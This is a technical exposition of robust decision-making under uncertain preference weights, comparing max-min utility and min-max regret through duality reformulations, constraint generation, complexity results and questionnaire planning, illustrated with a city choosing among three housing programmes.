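Vayanos and colleagues compared the two criteria on a randomly generated problem with ten options, ten attributes and no mistaken answers. They planned one set of questions to maximise worst-case utility and another to minimise worst-case regret, then calculated both measures for each set. They scaled worst-case utility from 0 (no questions asked) to 1 (weights fully known), and worst-case regret from 1 (no questions asked) to 0 (weights fully known), so lower regret is better.

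| Number of questions | Utility, max-min questions | Utility, regret questions | Regret, max-min questions | Regret, regret questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Average | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

On average, choosing questions to reduce regret, rather than by max-min utility, lowers normalised utility by 0.09 and normalised regret by 0.05. The two scales have different units, so the larger drop in utility doesn't show that max-min questions are better. After ten questions, the difference in regret is only 0.015. Vayanos and colleagues conclude that regret questions may be worth the extra computing time for someone who strongly prefers low regret.

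The table shows the effect of planning the questions for the wrong rule. For each measure, the final recommendation is the best one by that measure, so the figures don't show the effect of using the wrong rule to make the final choice. That effect could be considerably larger, as it is for A and B.

The figures also come from a single dataset, with each calculation limited to one hour. In another experiment in the paper, apparently on the same data, a longer run found four questions with a normalised utility of 0.88, compared with 0.78 in this table. The time limit therefore seems to have reduced utility in that row about as much as planning for the wrong rule did.

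## Computing the robust choice with optimisation

The city can apply either rule by hand because it has only three programmes and a weight set with two corners. But a weight set for twenty attributes can have more than a million corners, and the options may be all the routes through a road network. The analyst then has to write each rule in a form that standard optimisation software can solve.

### Merging the two levels of max-min utility

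Max-min utility is a nested optimisation problem. The inner problem finds the weights that give an option its lowest utility, and the outer problem finds the option for which this minimum is highest. Standard solvers take a single maximisation or minimisation. Linear programming duality turns the inner minimisation into a maximisation, which can then be combined with the outer one.

Write the weight set as all vectors u with Bu ≥ b, where each row of the matrix B and the matching entry of b represent one inequality. For a fixed option x, the inner problem is a linear program:

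minimise u·x subject to Bu ≥ b

We can find a lower limit on u·x by combining the inequalities. Multiply each one by a non-negative number and add them up. If the left-hand sides add up to u·x, the right-hand sides add up to a number that u·x can't fall below. With β as the list of multipliers, the best limit of this kind is the solution to the dual problem:

maximise b·β subject to Bᵀβ = x and β ≥ 0

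The best limit equals the true minimum whenever the weight set is bounded and not empty.

The city's weight set has four inequalities: u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0, u₁ + u₂ ≥ 1 and −u₁ − u₂ ≥ −1. The last two make the weights sum to 1. For programme A, multipliers of 70, 0, 30 and 0 give

100u₁ + 30u₂ = 70u₁ + 30(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 0 + 30

This proves that A is worth at least 30. No choice of multipliers gives a higher bound, because A is worth exactly 30 when all the weight is on fairness.

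The multipliers also show which statements a guarantee depends on. If the city says w is at least 0.25, the analyst adds the inequality 3u₁ − u₂ ≥ 0. A's utility equals 17.5(3u₁ − u₂) + 47.5(u₁ + u₂), so its guarantee is 47.5. If a statement's multiplier is zero, the city could withdraw it without lowering that option's guarantee.

Both levels are now maximisations, so the analyst can merge them:

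maximise b·β over x in R and β ≥ 0, subject to Bᵀβ = x

Vayanos and colleagues use this reformulation within a larger problem that also chooses the questions. The reformulation's size depends on the number of inequalities, not the number of corners. If each of twenty weights can range from −1 to 1, there are 40 inequalities, so the dual needs 40 multipliers and 20 equations.

For the city, the merged problem is to maximise a number t that is no larger than either of the chosen option's scores. If the city can split its budget between A and C, with a share s for A, the conditions are t ≤ 35 + 65s and t ≤ 60 − 30s. The solution is the split found earlier, s = 5/19, which guarantees about 52.1. If the city must pick one programme, each programme gets a variable that must be 0 or 1, and the problem becomes a mixed-integer linear program. A solver typically starts by solving the problem without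 the whole-number requirement, which here gives an upper limit of 52.1 on the guarantee. Restoring the requirement leads to B, which guarantees 45.

### Two ways to write min-max regret

Pairwise max regret is also a linear program, since it maximises u·(y − x) over the weight set. Its dual uses multipliers that are zero or negative, which reverse the inequalities and so give an upper limit. If the analyst can list the rivals, min-max regret becomes

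minimise t over x in R, subject for every rival y to
t ≥ b·β_y, Bᵀβ_y = y − x and β_y ≤ 0

Each rival needs its own block of multipliers because the adversary may use different weights with each one. For A against C, for example, the block proves that

−65u₁ + 30u₂ = 30(u₁ + u₂) − 95u₁ ≤ 30

so C can never beat A by more than 30 points.

The other way uses the corners of the weight set. The analyst first solves the ordinary problem at each corner uᵏ to find the best available utility there, vₖ, and then minimises t subject to t ≥ vₖ − uᵏ·x for every corner. For a budget split between A and C, the constraints are t ≥ 30s and t ≥ 65(1 − s), which give the same split as before.

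The better method depends on whether the list of rivals or the list of corners is shorter. With ten options and twenty weights that can each range from −1 to 1, the rival blocks need 400 multipliers, whereas the corner method needs more than a million constraints. When the options are routes through a city, each scored on ten attributes, there may be billions of rivals. But if the only information is that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1, there are ten corners, so the analyst can find the best route at each one and use the corner method.

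### Adding rivals and weights as needed

When both lists are too long, the analyst can start with a few pairs, each made up of a rival and a weight vector, and add others as they turn out to matter. Boutilier and colleagues use this method, known as constraint generation:

1. Find the option with the smallest max regret against the pairs collected so far.
2. Calculate that option's true max regret, along with the rival and weights that produce it.
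3. If the true figure is higher than the one from step 1, add this pair and return to step 1. If the two are equal, stop.

Step 1 gives a lower bound on the smallest possible max regret, because the adversary can use only the pairs collected so far. Step 2 gives an upper bound, because it computes the true max regret of an option the decision maker can always choose.

Suppose the city starts with no pairs, so that all three programmes tie, and the solver happens to return B:

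| Round | Pairs collected | Option chosen | Lower bound | True max regret | Pair added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | B | 0 | 55 | A at w = 1 |
| 2 | A at w = 1 | A | 0 | 30 | C at w = 0 |
| 3 | A at w = 1, C at w = 0 | A | 30 | 30 | None |

The method finds the right programme in round 2 but doesn't prove that it is right until round 3. If the analyst stops early, the two bounds show how far the current choice's max regret could be above the smallest possible one. After round 2, for instance, the city would know that A's max regret is at most 30 points above that minimum.

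Step 2 is harder because the adversary's weights and rival are both unknown and the utility formula multiplies them. Boutilier and colleagues remove these products when 0–1 variables describe the rival. They replace the product of a non-negative utility value U and a 0–1 variable I with a new variable Y, where Y ≤ U and Y ≤ I × (an upper limit on U). If I is 0, Y must be 0. If I is 1, Y can be as large as U, and it reaches U because the adversary is maximising. Step 2 then becomes a mixed-integer linear program.

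### Lists, regions and routes

The shape of the recommendation set largely determines how hard the calculation is:

| Recommendation set | Max-min utility | Min-max regret |
|---|---|---|
| List of m options | m small linear programs | m(m − 1) small linear programs |
| Region bounded by linear inequalities | One linear program | One linear program if the corners of the weight set can be listed, NP-hard in general |
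| Routes, knapsacks and other combinations | Can be NP-hard with only two attributes | Can be NP-hard with only two attributes |

No known method solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Many cases are still easy to solve.

In 2005, Igor Averbakh and Vasilij Lebedev proved the hardness result for regions where each weight has its own upper and lower limits. Max-min utility is easier because an option's utility is linear in the weights, so a solver that keeps moving towards lower utility will reach the minimum. Regret is convex in the weights and can have several separate peaks. If a solver starts at w = 0.2 and follows B's regret upwards, it will stop at w = 0, where the regret is 15, and miss the maximum of 55 at w = 1. Vayanos and colleagues point out that, for a related reason, the minimax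 theorem that simplifies max-min utility over convex sets doesn't apply to regret.

Two attributes are enough to make a route problem hard. Suppose a journey has several stages, and at stage i the traveller can take a road that takes aᵢ units of time and emits nothing, or one that takes no time and emits aᵢ units. A traveller who cared only about time could easily find the best route. If the weight w can be anything from 0 to 1, a route's worst case is the larger of its two totals. Minimising it means dividing the numbers aᵢ into two groups with totals as equal as possible, which is a well-known NP-hard problem. At w = 0 and w = 1 the best route has a weighted total of zero, so a route's regret equals its own weighted total, and min-max regret is equally hard. Panos Kouvelis and Gang Yu's 1997 book *Robust Discrete Optimization and Its Applications* is a standard source for hardness results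 with only two scenarios. A scenario is one set of objective coefficients, and each corner of a weight set gives one.

These problems are easier to solve when there are few corners. *Pseudo-polynomial algorithms for min-max and min-max regret problems*, by Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, gives methods for shortest paths, spanning trees and knapsacks that run in reasonable time if the numbers are not too large. For max-min utility, or its equivalent for costs, *Approximation of min–max and min–max regret versions of some combinatorial optimization problems* (2007) gives polynomial-time methods that get within any chosen percentage of the best value for the same three problems. Both results require a fixed number of scenarios.

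In a different model, every road or item has its own range of possible values, independent of the others. Each item is then a separate attribute, with a score of 1 if the option includes it and 0 if not. Finding the max-min choice is no harder than solving the ordinary problem, because in the worst case every item takes its lower limit. *Min-max and min-max regret versions of combinatorial optimization problems*, by Aissi, Bazgan and Vanderpooten, gives an example with six possible investments and a budget of 12. The max-min choice is investments 1, 3 and 5, with a guaranteed profit of 8, and the upper limits have no effect on it. The min-max regret choice is 1, 5 and 6, with a maximum regret of 7. If the upper limit for investment 3 rises from 5 to 8, the min-max regret choice becomes 3, 5 and 6.

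Under this model, an option's regret is highest when the items it includes are worth as little as possible and all the others are worth as much as possible. The analyst can therefore find its max regret by solving the ordinary problem once with those values. *A linear programming based heuristic framework for min-max regret combinatorial optimization problems* (2016) points out that even this step is NP-hard for problems such as the knapsack. *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) shows that the regret versions of many such problems belong to a class thought to be harder than that of the ordinary versions, because just checking a proposed answer can require solving an NP-hard problem. *Benchmarking Problems for Robust Discrete Optimization* (2022) notes that some cases remain easy, such as choosing a fixed number of items from a list, which takes only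 polynomial time.

Choosing by lottery makes the calculation easier and lowers the expected regret. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) proves that if the ordinary problem can be solved in polynomial time, the best lottery over its solutions can be found in polynomial time too, whether the uncertainty consists of listed scenarios or separate ranges. The result doesn't extend to general convex weight sets, for which even calculating the max regret of a given solution can be NP-hard. Preference statements can produce such sets, since a comparison between two options usually restricts several weights together.

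### Approximations from a single weight vector

Solving the ordinary problem at each corner and keeping the solution with the best worst case can give a result far from the robust optimum. Aissi and colleagues show this with a road network and two scenarios. The best route in each scenario costs 0 in that scenario and 2ⁿ − 1 in the other, while a direct road costs 1 in both. With n = 10, the method picks a route that could cost 1,023 instead of the direct road.

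Averaging the corners is safer for regret, because if the weight set has k corners, the best option at their average has a max regret of at most k times the smallest possible. Aissi and colleagues credit this result to Kouvelis and Yu. Rank-order-centroid weights for n attributes are the average of n corners, so the best option under those weights has a max regret of at most n times the smallest possible, even if the analyst never calculates regret. This bound is weak when n is large.

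Max-min utility has no such guarantee. For example, a programme that scored 100 for effectiveness and 0 for fairness would beat B by 50 to 45 at the average weights, but its worst-case utility would be zero.

The factor for regret falls to 2, however many corners there are, if the weight set is symmetric about a central point m. Adam Kasperski and Paweł Zieliński proved this in 2006 for separate ranges, where m is the midpoint of every range. The proof is short. Let x be the best option at m and z any other option. Let u and y be the weights and rival that produce x's max regret. By symmetry, the mirror-image weights 2m − u are also in the set. The max regret of z is at least u·(y − z), and it is also at least (2m − u)·(x − z). These two amounts add up to

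u·(y − x) + 2m·(x − z)

The first term is x's max regret, and the second can't be negative because x is best at m. So x's max regret is at most twice z's.

The city's weight set is symmetric about w = 0.5, where A is the best programme. This alone implies that A's max regret is at most twice the smallest possible. A's max regret is 30, compared with 20.5 for the best budget split.

The symmetry condition often fails. With three or more attributes, the set of non-negative weights that sum to 1 has no centre of symmetry, and answers to questions usually destroy any symmetry a set has. Even when symmetry holds, the guarantee can be useless. If every weight can range from −1 to 1, the central point gives every option a utility of zero, so all options tie there. Every option's max regret is therefore within a factor of 2 of the smallest, so the guarantee gives no reason to choose one option over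 another.

### Utilities built from small groups of attributes

A weighted sum can't express the fact that a buyer may want a pool only if the house also has a large yard and a fence. Generalised additive utility can, because it adds up terms that each depend on a small group of attributes:

u(x) = f₁(x[1]) + f₂(x[2]) + … + f_K(x[K])

Here x[k] is the part of option x that concerns group k, and groups can overlap. Each combination within a group, such as a large yard with a fence and a pool, has its own utility value. The total utility of x is the sum of the values for the combinations it contains, so it is linear in these unknown values, which play the same role as weights.

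Boutilier and colleagues applied constraint generation to two large problems of this type, in which each unknown value had its own upper and lower limits. Pairwise max regret is then easy to calculate, because each group contributes the rival's upper limit minus the chosen option's lower limit, or zero if the two options have the same combination in that group.

| | House purchase | Car rental |
|---|---|---|
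| Attributes | 20 | 26 |
| Possible combinations | 47,775,744 | 61,917,360,000 |
| Groups of attributes | 29 | 36 |
| Unknown utility values | 160 | 435 |
| Constraints generated | 7 | 63 |
| Time | 0.48 seconds | 15 seconds |

They ran these tests on 3 GHz computers, with limits they chose by hand. On randomly generated problems, the running time grew exponentially with the number of attributes, but the number of constraints stayed small, averaging 47 for problems with 30 attributes and about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ combinations. Narrower limits cut both the time and the number of constraints, so the calculation gets faster as people's answers narrow the limits. The analyst can also save time after each answer by reusing the constraints from the previous calculation.

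Stopping the method early loses fairly little. In one car-rental problem, it needed 57 constraints and about 25 seconds to finish, but it generated the first 30 constraints in under 9 seconds, and most of the rise in the lower bound came early.

These timings apply only when each value has separate limits. A comparison between two whole houses links many values in one inequality, so the regret is no longer a simple sum over groups. Boutilier and colleagues handle this case with the more complicated version of step 2 described above.

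When groups overlap, questions about a single group's value also have no definite answer. If two groups both include the yard, the analyst can add 5 to every value for a large yard in one group and subtract 5 in the other without changing the utility of any house. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, solve this by choosing a reference option and asking about each group while the other attributes in overlapping groups stay at their reference levels. Most questions then involve only a few attributes, but people also have to judge some complete options, at most two for each group, to put the groups on a common scale.

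### RIGA, a genetic algorithm for larger problems

Some problems are too large for exact methods, particularly when the analyst must recalculate the regret after every answer. RIGA, the method of Benabbou and colleagues, limits the work by considering only a small population of promising solutions. A genetic algorithm normally combines and alters solutions. RIGA combines and alters weight vectors instead, and uses an existing method for the ordinary problem to find a good solution for each one:

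1. Start with the corners of the weight set and a good solution for each.
2. Create new weight vectors by mixing pairs of existing ones at random and sometimes altering the result, and find a good solution for each.
3. Ask the person to compare solutions until the smallest max regret within the population is below a chosen threshold.
4. Keep the solution with the smallest max regret and those with the most similar scores, then return to step 2.

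After a set number of rounds, RIGA recommends the solution with the smallest max regret in the final population. Benabbou and colleagues prove that it can run in polynomial time with a polynomial number of questions if the ordinary problem has an exact or approximate polynomial-time method.

They tested it on knapsack problems with 100 items, using simulated people who answered without mistakes. The error is the gap between the recommended solution and the best one under the simulated person's true weights. With six attributes and a weighted sum, the averages over 50 runs were:

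| Method | Time (seconds) | Questions | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGA | 0.38 | 14.1 | 0.71% |
| NEMO, a genetic algorithm that alters solutions | 5.60 | 15.0 | 1.86% |
| IEEP, an exact method using corners | 27.46 | 25.1 | 0.19% |
| Listing the undominated solutions first | 372.18 | 32.7 | 0.19% |
| Local search with questions | 600.21 | 52.7 | 0.09% |

RIGA was the fastest and needed the fewest questions, but three of the other methods had smaller errors. The time for the fourth method doesn't include producing the list. On routes through 300 cities with six attributes, a version of RIGA that used quick approximate solutions took about 185 seconds and 24 questions, with an error of 1.12%.

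Altering the weights seems important. When Benabbou and colleagues applied the same steps directly to the solutions, the average error on five-attribute knapsacks rose from 0.09% to 5.39%.

RIGA doesn't guarantee the quality of its recommendation. It calculates regret only against its own population, so a much better solution could exist outside the population even when the max regret within it is zero. IEEP does give a guarantee if it has exact solutions to the ordinary problem, but it depends on listing corners. With a utility function that allows interactions between attributes, IEEP exceeded the 30-minute limit on knapsacks with four or more attributes.

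### When the utility curve is unknown

So far, each option's scores have been certain and only the weights or values have been unknown. Preference robust optimisation applies max-min utility to choices with uncertain outcomes, where the analyst doesn't know the shape of the person's utility curve. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation*, attribute the approach to Benjamin Armbruster and Erick Delage. Armbruster and Delage keep every curve that is consistent with the person's answers, instead of fitting just one, and choose the option with the highest worst-case expected utility.

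Suppose a programme could house anywhere from 0 to 100 families. Set the utility of housing 0 families at 0 and of housing 100 at 1, and assume that the official is averse to risk. The utility curve is then concave, meaning that each extra family adds no more utility than the one before. Programme E has an even chance of housing 20 or 70 families, and programme F will certainly house 44. Every concave curve lies on or above the straight line joining its endpoints, and that line is also a possible curve, so it is the worst case for both programmes. It gives E a utility of 0.45 and F a utility of 0.44. With no further information, the cautious rule therefore selects the programme with the higher average, E, even though the official dislikes risk.

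Now suppose the official says that housing 40 families for certain is at least as good as an even chance of housing 0 or 100. The utility of 40 must then be at least 0.5. The worst possible curve rises in a straight line from 0 at 0 families to 0.5 at 40, then in another straight line to 1 at 100. On this curve, E is worth 0.5 and F about 0.53, so the choice switches to F.

The analyst can solve this with linear programming because only the curve's heights at 20, 40, 44 and 70 families matter. These four heights are the unknowns, as the weights were before, and the probabilities of the outcomes act as the scores. The curve must rise, be concave and agree with the official's answer, and these requirements are all linear inequalities in the heights. Chen and colleagues describe how Jian Hu and Sanjay Mehrotra arrived at a linear program in a different way. A utility curve that rises from 0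 to 1 has the same form as a cumulative probability distribution, so Hu and Mehrotra described the possible curves with the kind of conditions that statisticians place on averages.

With several attributes, the unknown utility function is a surface instead of a curve. *Multi-Attribute Utility Preference Robust Optimization* approximates it with flat pieces, which again leaves a finite number of unknown heights. The approximation needs more pieces as the number of attributes grows. Jian Hu, Dali Zhang, Huifu Xu and Sainan Zhang consider people whose preferences vary from one occasion to the next. They treat the utility function as random and guard against the worst distribution it could have.

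To make the worst case less extreme, Chen and colleagues ask about the outcome where the highest and lowest possible curves are furthest apart. They find this outcome by solving a series of linear programs. They prove that, under certain conditions, the set of possible curves eventually shrinks to the true one.

People may also give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) allows for this in a model that measures the capital needed to cover a financial risk. It treats both the value of each outcome and the weighting of probabilities as unknown. These two unknowns multiply each other, as weights and scores did when White, Sage and Dozono treated both as uncertain. To keep the inequalities linear, Zhang and colleagues design four types of question whose answers don't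 involve such products, and choose the questions by solving mixed-integer linear programs.

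## What a question is worth and how to plan a questionnaire in advance

The calculations so far take the weight set as given. If the city answers some questions, the analyst can shrink that set before recommending a programme. But people tire after about ten questions, so it matters which ones the analyst asks.

### The worth of a single question

Max-min utility and min-max regret both judge an option by its worst case, so it is natural to judge a question by its least helpful answer. For each possible answer, the analyst updates the weight set and finds the best guarantee then available. The lowest of these guarantees is what the question secures, whatever the person says. The question's *worth* is the improvement over not asking:

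worth = lowest of the best guarantees after each answer − best guarantee now

For min-max regret, the worth is the fall in max regret after the answer that reduces it least.

The city can compare its three programmes in three ways. Each comparison splits the range of w at the point where the two programmes have equal utility:

| Question | Answer | Remaining w | Best guaranteed utility | Smallest max regret |
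|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 to 1 | 45 (B) | 30 (A) |
| A or B? | A | 0.214 to 1 | 45 (A or B) | 9.6 (A) |
| A or B? | B | 0 to 0.214 | 54.6 (C) | 0 (C) |
| B or C? | B | 0.6 to 1 | 72 (A) | 0 (A) |
| B or C? | C | 0 to 0.6 | 45 (B or C) | 27 (B or C) |
| A or C? | A | 0.316 to 1 | 52.1 (A) | 0 (A) |
| A or C? | C | 0 to 0.316 | 52.1 (C) | 0 (C) |

Under max-min utility, "A or C?" is worth 7.1 points and the other two questions are worth nothing. B already guarantees 45. If the city answers "A" to "A or B?", w could still be 0.214, where A is worth only 45. If it answers "C" to "B or C?", w could still be 0.6, where C is worth only 45.

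Under min-max regret, all three questions are worth asking. "A or C?" is worth 30 points because it reveals which programme is best. "A or B?" is worth 20.4 points, even though B is never the best programme. The answer "A" rules out the low values of w at which A could lose most, and the answer "B" shows that C is best. "B or C?" is worth only 3 points.

An analyst who accepts a max regret of up to 10 points could therefore ask either "A or B?" or "A or C?" and be sure of stopping after one question. Under max-min utility, the analyst would have no reason to ask "A or B?".

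Counting only the least helpful answer is cautious, but it ignores how much the other answer could help. The most valuable single answer in the table is "B" in reply to "B or C?", which guarantees the city 72 points. If every w were equally likely and the analyst averaged the guarantees over the two answers, "B or C?" would come first, with 55.8 points against 52.1 for "A or C?". An analyst who maximised expected utility under the same assumption would gain 4.7 points from "A or C?", 4.2 from "A or B?" and 0.9 from "B or C?". This is the same order as under regret.

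### When no question can raise the guarantee

However many questions the city answers, the analyst can't guarantee in advance that the city will get more than 52.1 points, because its true w might be 6/19, where no programme is worth more than that. When the city must pick one programme, asking "A or C?" raises the guarantee from 45 to the maximum of 52.1.

If the city can split its budget, no question can improve its guarantee, because the best split is worth 52.1 at every w, which is already the ceiling. Vayanos and colleagues prove more generally that if the recommendation set is convex, the guarantee after the worst answers is the same with any number of questions as with none.

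The proof uses the minimax theorem. Once the answers are in, the analyst can guarantee as much by choosing before learning the exact weights as by choosing afterwards. The guarantee is therefore the value of the best option at the least favourable weights that fit the answers. Every weight vector in the original set fits some pattern of answers, so an adversary who controls the answers can always make them fit the least favourable weights in that set. The argument holds whether the analyst fixes the questions in advance or adapts them to earlier answers.

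Regret behaves differently:

| Question | Guaranteed utility, one programme | Guaranteed utility, split budget | Max regret, one programme | Max regret, split budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 52.1 | 30 | 20.5 |
| B or C? | 45 | 52.1 | 27 | 14.2 |
| A or B? | 45 | 52.1 | 9.6 | 8.4 |
| A or C? | 52.1 | 52.1 | 0 | 0 |

The minimax theorem doesn't apply to regret, so the order of moves matters even when the city can split its budget. The city would have zero regret at every w if it knew w before choosing. Choosing first leaves it with a max regret of at least 20.5, and questions can close that gap.

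A city with a divisible budget can still benefit from answering questions, despite the result for max-min utility. If the analyst asks "B or C?" and the city says "B", it can put everything into A and be sure of at least 72 points. If it says "C", it is no worse off than before. Even "A or C?" can help, although the guarantee stays at 52.1 after either answer. If the city says "A" and its true w is 0.8, moving the whole budget to A raises its utility from 52.1 to 86. Max-min utility assigns these questions no value because it counts only the least favourable case, so it is a poor guide to whether to ask when options can be mixed freely.

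### Planning several questions at once

An analyst who uses a paper questionnaire has to fix every question before seeing any answer. The same is true of a controlled study in which all participants must get the same questions. Vayanos and colleagues describe this offline problem as a sequence of four moves:

1. The analyst chooses K pairwise comparison queries.
2. An imaginary adversary chooses the answers.
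3. The analyst sees the answers and recommends an option.
4. The adversary chooses the weights, among those that fit the answers, that make the recommended option worth least.

With q for the list of questions, s for the answers and U(q, s) for the weights that fit them, the problem is

max over q of ( min over s of ( max over x in R of ( min over u in U(q, s) of u·x ) ) )

For min-max regret, the maxima and minima swap places, and in the last move the adversary picks a rival option as well as the weights. The options in the questions come from a finite list, which can differ from the recommendation set. For example, a firm can ask about a product that is out of stock and recommend one it hasn't made yet.

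In the model, a person can answer each question in three ways: they prefer one option, prefer the other, or are indifferent. Ten questions therefore have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 answer patterns. Vayanos and colleagues show that the analyst can ignore indifference, which leaves 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If the inequalities allow ties, any weights that fit "indifferent" also fit both definite answers, so the adversary loses nothing by always giving a definite answer. The analyst can also leave contradictory patterns in the problem. No weights fit them, so the lowest utility is taken over an empty set and counts as infinite, and the adversary never chooses them.

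Suppose the analyst plans to ask the city both "A or B?" and "B or C?". There are four answer patterns:

- "A" and "B" mean that w is at least 0.6, and A guarantees 72.
- "A" and "C" mean that w is between 0.214 and 0.6, and all three programmes guarantee exactly 45.
- "B" and "C" mean that w is at most 0.214, and C guarantees 54.6.
- "B" and "B" contradict each other.

Under max-min utility, the pair of questions guarantees only 45, no improvement over asking nothing, while "A or C?" alone guarantees 52.1. Under min-max regret, the pair limits the maximum regret to 9.6, no better than "A or B?" alone. Adding questions never makes the guarantee worse, but a longer questionnaire can be worth less than a single well-chosen question.

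With three programmes, an analyst can check every questionnaire by hand. With twenty, there are 190 possible comparisons and about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ different questionnaires of ten comparisons.

### Choosing what to find out

In most models of robust optimisation with several stages, uncertain quantities become known at fixed times without the decision-maker doing anything to learn them. A firm, for instance, learns tomorrow's demand tomorrow whatever it does today. With a questionnaire, the analyst learns only the answers to the questions they chose to ask. Researchers call this *decision-dependent information discovery*.

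Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu (2025) treat the problem generally in *Robust Optimization with Decision-Dependent Information Discovery* and give several other examples. A drug company learns whether a treatment works only if it pays for a trial, and an oil company learns the exact volume of an offshore reservoir only if it builds a platform and drills. Research on such problems began in the late 1990s, mostly on cases with a limited number of outcomes whose probabilities were known.

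Their model has a 0–1 variable for each uncertain quantity, equal to 1 if the decision maker pays to observe it. The moves follow the same order as in the offline problem. The decision maker chooses what to observe, an adversary sets the observed values, the decision maker acts, and the adversary then gives the unobserved quantities the worst values consistent with the observed ones.

The decision maker's action can depend on the observations, and describing every possible response may be impossible. An earlier method divided the range of each uncertain quantity into intervals and fixed one response for each combination of intervals. Vayanos, Georghiou and Yu give a small example with two uncertain quantities in which that method needs 1,999 breakpoints on each range, and more than 80 million 0–1 variables, to find any workable solution. They instead choose a few candidate plans in advance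 and pick the best one once the observations arrive, and four plans are enough to solve the example exactly.

They also tested the method on a problem in which an agent can pay to open some of 50 boxes and then keep one of the opened boxes. With ten candidate plans, the method took about 2 seconds on average and raised the guaranteed prize by 128% compared with choosing one box in advance. The interval method took 6,713 seconds and raised the prize by 116%. Having only a few plans can be useful in itself because, for example, an emergency service that sends helicopters to survey damage can train its teams in only a few responses.

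In another of their tests, which is closer to the city's problem, a system asks people to rate items from 0 to 1 and then recommends a mixture of items. With 30 items, nine questions and mixtures of up to five items, the candidate plans raised guaranteed utility by 53% on average over a mixture fixed in advance, compared with 10% for the interval method. Without the five-item limit, the recommendation set would be convex, and by the minimax argument the ratings could not raise the guarantee at all.

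Ratings fit this general model because each answer gives the value of an uncertain quantity. A pairwise comparison shows only which side of a boundary the weights lie on, and the boundary depends on the question, so Vayanos and colleagues had to develop a separate method for comparisons.

### Turning the plan into one optimisation problem

The first step is to have the analyst choose a recommendation for every possible pattern of answers in advance, rather than wait for the answers before choosing x. The analyst chooses K questions and 2ᴷ recommendations together to make the lowest guarantee among the patterns as high as possible. This removes a level of nesting without changing the problem, because the recommendation for one pattern has no effect on the others. For the city, the best plan with one question is to ask "A or C?" and recommend whichever programme the city names.

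The second step applies duality to each pattern, as in the earlier reformulation of max-min utility. The answers are now among the inequalities, so they get multipliers too. Write dₖ for the scores of the option the person chose in question k minus the scores of the option they rejected. With Bu ≥ b as the starting weight set and Γ as the error budget for mistaken answers, the guarantee for x is

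max of b·β − Γ × (largest αₖ), subject to α₁d₁ + … + α_K d_K + Bᵀβ = x, with α ≥ 0 and β ≥ 0

Here αₖ is the multiplier on the answer to question k. In the housing example, the answer "A" to "A or C?" gives the inequality 65u₁ − 30u₂ ≥ 0, and a multiplier of 14/19 on it proves A's guarantee:

100u₁ + 30u₂ = (14/19)(65u₁ − 30u₂) + 52.1(u₁ + u₂) ≥ 52.1

The multiplier also shows how much an error in the answer could lower the guarantee. If the city's answer may be wrong by up to Γ points of utility, A's guarantee falls by 14/19, or about 0.74, of a point for each point of Γ. C's guarantee after the answer "C" falls more slowly, by 5/19 of a point. With Γ = 2, for example, the guaranteed utility from asking the question is about 50.6 instead of 52.1. Once Γ reaches about 9.6, it is no higher than the 45 that B guarantees without the question, so under max-min utility the question is no longer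 worth asking.

The third step lets the solver choose the questions. For each question, every option on the list gets two 0–1 variables, one marking it as the first option in the comparison and one marking it as the second. The score difference dₖ then depends on these variables, and the formula multiplies it by αₖ. Replacing these products with new variables and linear inequalities, as in the regret calculation for 0–1 options, gives a mixed-integer linear program.

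The program is large because every pattern of answers needs its own multipliers and recommendation. With ten questions, twenty options, and ten weights that can each range from −1 to 1, the 1,024 patterns need about 441,000 continuous variables. For min-max regret, each pattern needs a separate block for each rival option, which brings the total to nearly 9 million.

### Adding answer patterns as needed

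Only a few of the patterns usually determine the guarantee. Vayanos and colleagues exploit this with *column-and-constraint generation*, which resembles the method of adding rivals and weights for min-max regret. It works when the recommendation set is a finite list:

1. Find the best questions and recommendations, taking only the patterns collected so far into account.
2. For those questions, find the pattern that leaves the lowest guarantee.
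3. If this guarantee is lower than the figure from step 1, add the pattern and return to step 1. If they are equal, stop.

The two steps again bound the best possible figure, this time from above in step 1 and from below in step 2. Suppose the city will answer one question and the solver happens to start with "A or B?":

| Round | Answers considered | Question chosen | Upper bound | Utility it secures | Answer added |
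|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A or B? | None | 45 | First option preferred |
| 2 | First option preferred | B or C? | 72 | 45 | Second option preferred |
| 3 | Both | A or C? | 52.1 | 52.1 | None |

In round 2 the solver chooses "B or C?" because its problem so far includes only the favourable answer, "B", which guarantees 72. Step 2 then finds the unfavourable answer. One question has only two possible answers, so the method saves nothing here, but with ten questions it may stop long before it has collected all 1,024 answer patterns.

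The order of the questions doesn't matter in this model, but a solver may treat each order as a different solution, and ten questions can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways. Vayanos and colleagues add constraints that allow only one order and forbid repeated questions.

They also use a faster greedy method. It finds the best single question, keeps it, finds the best second question to go with it, and continues until there are K questions. The questions are still all fixed in advance, but the analyst never reconsiders the early ones, so the final set may not be the best.

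### Why planning is hard

Computing what a given questionnaire guarantees under either rule is NP-hard, even with only two options to recommend. For max-min utility, Vayanos and colleagues prove this using the problem of dividing whole numbers into two groups with equal totals, which is also used to prove that choosing a route is hard.

The proof gives each number aᵢ its own weight, which can lie anywhere from 0 to 1, and question i asks whether that weight is above or below one half. If the numbers add up to 2W, the scores of the two options can be set so that the better guarantee after any pattern of answers is

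| (sum of the aᵢ whose answer was "above") − W |

The adversary minimizes this quantity, which can reach zero exactly when some of the numbers add up to W. Anyone who could quickly calculate what the questionnaire guarantees could therefore also solve the grouping problem. The difficulty comes from the number of answer patterns, which doubles with each question. If the questionnaire is short, the analyst can check every pattern.

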